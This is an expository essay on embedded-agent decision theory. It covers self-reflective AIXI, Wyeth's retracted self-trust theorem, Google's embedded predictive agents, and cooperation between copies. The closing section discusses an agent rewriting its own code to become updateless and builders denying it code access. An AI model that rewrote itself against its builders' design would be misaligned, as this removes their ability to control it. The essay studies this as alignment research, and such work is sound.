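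*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines planners between the extremes. A $k$-step planner picks its next $k$ actions as AIXI would and relies on its self-model after that. A two-step planner chooses both the jump and the first stroke, so it jumps if a single decision settles whether it sinks. It also walks into the radioactive room if the radiation strikes on the next action. A larger $k$ makes the agent more confident in itself, whether or not that confidence is justified.

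Accidents can supply the missing evidence. Wyeth considers worlds in which corruption has some fixed chance of replacing the agent's action with any other. If the environment, the policy and the corruption are all computable with a reflective oracle, the agent's estimates approach the true values, and its choices become nearly optimal given the corruption it still expects. For example, an agent that accidentally enters the water once in a hundred cycles will soon observe itself swimming. Wyeth acknowledges that this assumption builds in exploration that the agent doesn't have to choose. As with other exploration, some of the accidental actions may be fatal.

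### The theorem about self-trust

Without such accidents, Wyeth hoped that enough confidence at the start would do. His theorem concerns a deterministic environment $\psi$ with rewards between 0 and 1. Write $\psi^{\pi_S}$ for the distribution over histories that results when self-reflective AIXI acts in $\psi$. The theorem says that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that if

$$\xi\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S},$$

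then the agent's value in $\psi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The condition means that the agent gives at least $1-\delta$ of its initial belief to the truth about its world and about its own way of choosing. He summed up the idea as "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal."

He has since added a notice that the theorem is broken. One step of the proof assumes that the agent's estimates for actions it wouldn't take are accurate, but they can be too low. He thinks the result might be repairable with "cooperative" oracles, but doesn't believe the theorem is true as stated.

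The two-islands example shows why high self-trust may not help. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that it is in the true world and follows its own policy. Suppose also that this policy is to stay ashore. To evaluate jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. This rules out the 99% hypothesis, so the agent must rely on the remaining 1%. If the hypotheses in which it swims make up less than two-thirds of that 1%, jumping looks worse than staying, so the agent stays, as the 99% hypothesis predicted. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% changes nothing, because jumping refutes the hypothesis however probable it was.

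If the agent's policy is instead to jump and swim, the jump doesn't rule out the 99% hypothesis, which predicts a swim. Jumping is then worth at least 8.9, so the agent jumps. Both outcomes are consistent, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one occurs. A cooperative oracle would presumably have to select the better outcome.

The trap depends on the agent treating the action it is considering as evidence about itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* is inconsistent about whether Self-AIXI does this, though Wyeth thinks it is meant to. Wyeth and colleagues call an agent that leaves its self-model unchanged while it compares actions "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". Such an agent does well on the islands if it is 99% confident in its own policy. That policy includes swimming when in the water, even if the agent never gets there, and considering a jump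 doesn't lower the agent's confidence in it. Jumping is then worth at least 8.9, so staying ashore is no longer consistent.

But the causal version fails in a different case, so neither way of using the current action works in both. A job pays 10 if the agent works on it two days in a row, and each day of rest pays 4. The self-model gives 30% to a policy that always works and 70% to one that always rests. If the agent counts today's work as evidence that it is a worker, it compares 10 for working with 8 for resting, and it works. The causal version thinks it will probably rest tomorrow whatever it does today. It values work at $0.3\times10+0.7\times4=5.8$ and rest at $4+0.7\times4=6.8$, so it rests. But if it had worked today, it would have chosen to finish the job tomorrow, because working would then pay 10 and resting only 4.

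Wyeth still called the theory unfinished in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, published ten days after the post on self-reflective AIXI. No title in the list of Wyeth's posts up to mid-August 2026 mentions a repair of the theorem, so the theorem should be treated as a conjecture that its author doubts.

### An agent that reads its own code

Wyeth's open question about actions that an agent is nearly sure it won't take matters more if the agent reads its own source code. An agent becomes sure of its behaviour only slowly through experience, but reading the code could make it sure at once, even about situations it has never met.

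Suppose the agent has read its code and gives a probability of one in a billion to leaving the lamp dark. That probability is divided between hypotheses in which the agent misread its code and hypotheses in which its circuits are failing. If failing circuits account for 99.9% of it, the agent expects a dark lamp to mean a breakdown and keeps the lamp lit, but if misreading accounts for 99.9%, it judges the dark lamp sensibly. The value it assigns to an ordinary action therefore depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. Experience hardly affects that ratio, because the agent never leaves the lamp dark. The proof-searching agent in the five-and-ten problem was in a similar position when it rejected the larger bill.

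*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses "grain of uncertainty" to mean that every finite history has nonzero probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition, but the condition doesn't limit how misleading the expected value of an unlikely action can be.

Reading its own code should help the agent on the islands, because the code determines that it would swim if it jumped. The causal version can use this knowledge. Self-reflective AIXI may have to discard it when it considers jumping, if the same code also implies that it stays ashore.

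### Choosing among predetermined universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change only the weights on policies, and its percepts change only the weights on environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a team at Google published in November 2025, describes an agent that combines the two kinds of belief. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. An action can therefore change the agent's beliefs about the world, and a percept can change its beliefs about itself.

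The paper defines one agent that plans all its later actions, as joint AIXI does, and others that plan $k$ steps ahead and then rely on the self-model. The self-model learns to predict the agent's planning. Once its predictions reflect $k$ steps of planning, planning another $k$ steps amounts to planning about $2k$ steps ahead, and so on. The paper shows that, under further assumptions, the $k$-step agents come to act like full planners for any $k$. Some such assumption is needed because a one-step planner can get stuck on the shore.

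These agents can give all their weight to universes in which everything is fixed in advance and still have a reason to prefer one action. Suppose that three deterministic universes fit the history so far. In the first, with weight 0.5, the agent lights the lamp and earns 5. In the second, with weight 0.3, it leaves the lamp dark and earns 2. In the third, with weight 0.2, it lights the lamp and earns 1. Lighting the lamp excludes the second universe, and the expected reward in the other two is

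$$\frac{0.5\times5+0.2\times1}{0.7}\approx3.9.$$

Leaving the lamp dark excludes both universes in which the agent lights it and gives an expected reward of 2. The agent lights the lamp and learns from its next percept which of the two remaining universes it is in.

Like Christiano's Model 2, none of the three universes takes the action as an input. AIXI finds no difference between its options under Model 2, but this agent does find one, because it works out which universes remain if it lights the lamp. According to the paper, such agents act as if their actions decide which universe they live in. If the prior has a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to those of the real universe, and the agent then can't distinguish that universe from one it has chosen.

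This is a good answer to existential despair as long as each available action occurs in some sensible universe. Otherwise the agent has the same problem as one that has read its own code.

### Similar agents

Combining the two sets of beliefs lets an agent learn about others from its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons why agents may resemble each other. They may have a common origin, like two AI systems built from the same base model, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to the same problem. A universal prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents because such universes have shorter descriptions. If one agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 to specify that the program runs twice. The prior therefore gives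 the universe with two copies about $2^{980}$ times as much weight.

This can change what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects), let $c_C$ be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and $c_D$ the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth $3c_C$ and defecting is worth $1+3c_D$, so the agent cooperates when

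$$c_C-c_D>\tfrac13.$$

An exact copy always makes the same choice as the agent, so the agent cooperates. The other player may instead have started as the same program and then been trained differently. If it cooperates 80% of the time when the agent cooperates and 30% of the time when the agent defects, the agent expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.9 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.2 from defecting, so it defects. Earlier theories of cooperation between similar programs often assumed that the players could read each other's code or were given a similarity score. This agent can infer the connection from its experience and its prior.

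The paper proves that such agents, given a grain of truth, approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' choices correlate with its own. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions that no agent takes. For example, two copies that have always defected may each believe that cooperating would not stop the other from defecting, and they will never observe anything that contradicts this. Under additional conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, where their beliefs match the actual similarities between them. The theorems therefore show that copies can settle into cooperation, but do not establish whether they will.

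Cooperation could also weaken as the agents become sure of it. After a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent would consider its own defection very improbable. If it did defect, either its copy would defect too and it would receive 1, or the defection would be a fault in this agent alone and it would receive 4. If it thinks a lone fault is more than two-thirds likely, it expects a higher payoff from defecting than the 3 it gets from cooperating. An exact copy with the same history would reason in the same way and defect in the same round. Unlike the swimmer, the agents would then be testing their mistaken belief by acting on it, and the payoff of 1 would show them both that it was wrong.

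### Evidential, but not updateless

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* follow evidential decision theory (EDT), as does self-reflective AIXI. The Google team prefers EDT to causal decision theory because it makes cooperation between similar agents possible, and because current AI models already estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The team doesn't use functional decision theory because it considers the theory hard to formalise in this setting.

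These agents update on everything they perceive before they choose, so they do not follow updateless decision theory (UDT), although cooperating with a copy may resemble it. In the earlier coin-toss example, they would therefore refuse to hand over the \$100 that a UDT agent pays.

In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Wyeth defends updating from an agent builder's standpoint. He accepts that a capable agent would want to bind itself to future bargains of this kind, but he objects to an agent that honours every bargain it would have accepted before it knew anything. With a prior over all computable worlds, such an agent might give up resources in the actual world in return for benefits in worlds that its builders already know are not their own. He considers that a failure of alignment, and wants agents to keep updating at least until they know as much as people do.

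An opponent can reply that an agent which wants to become updateless will rewrite itself at the first opportunity, so its builders might as well make it updateless from the start. Wyeth suggests either denying the agent access to its own code during this period or designing it so that it doesn't want to make the change yet. The first option would leave the agent unable to bind its later selves to its present plans. Wyeth doesn't consider that a serious flaw. He thinks an agent's inability to fully trust its future selves is a core problem of being part of the world that researchers shouldn't assume away.
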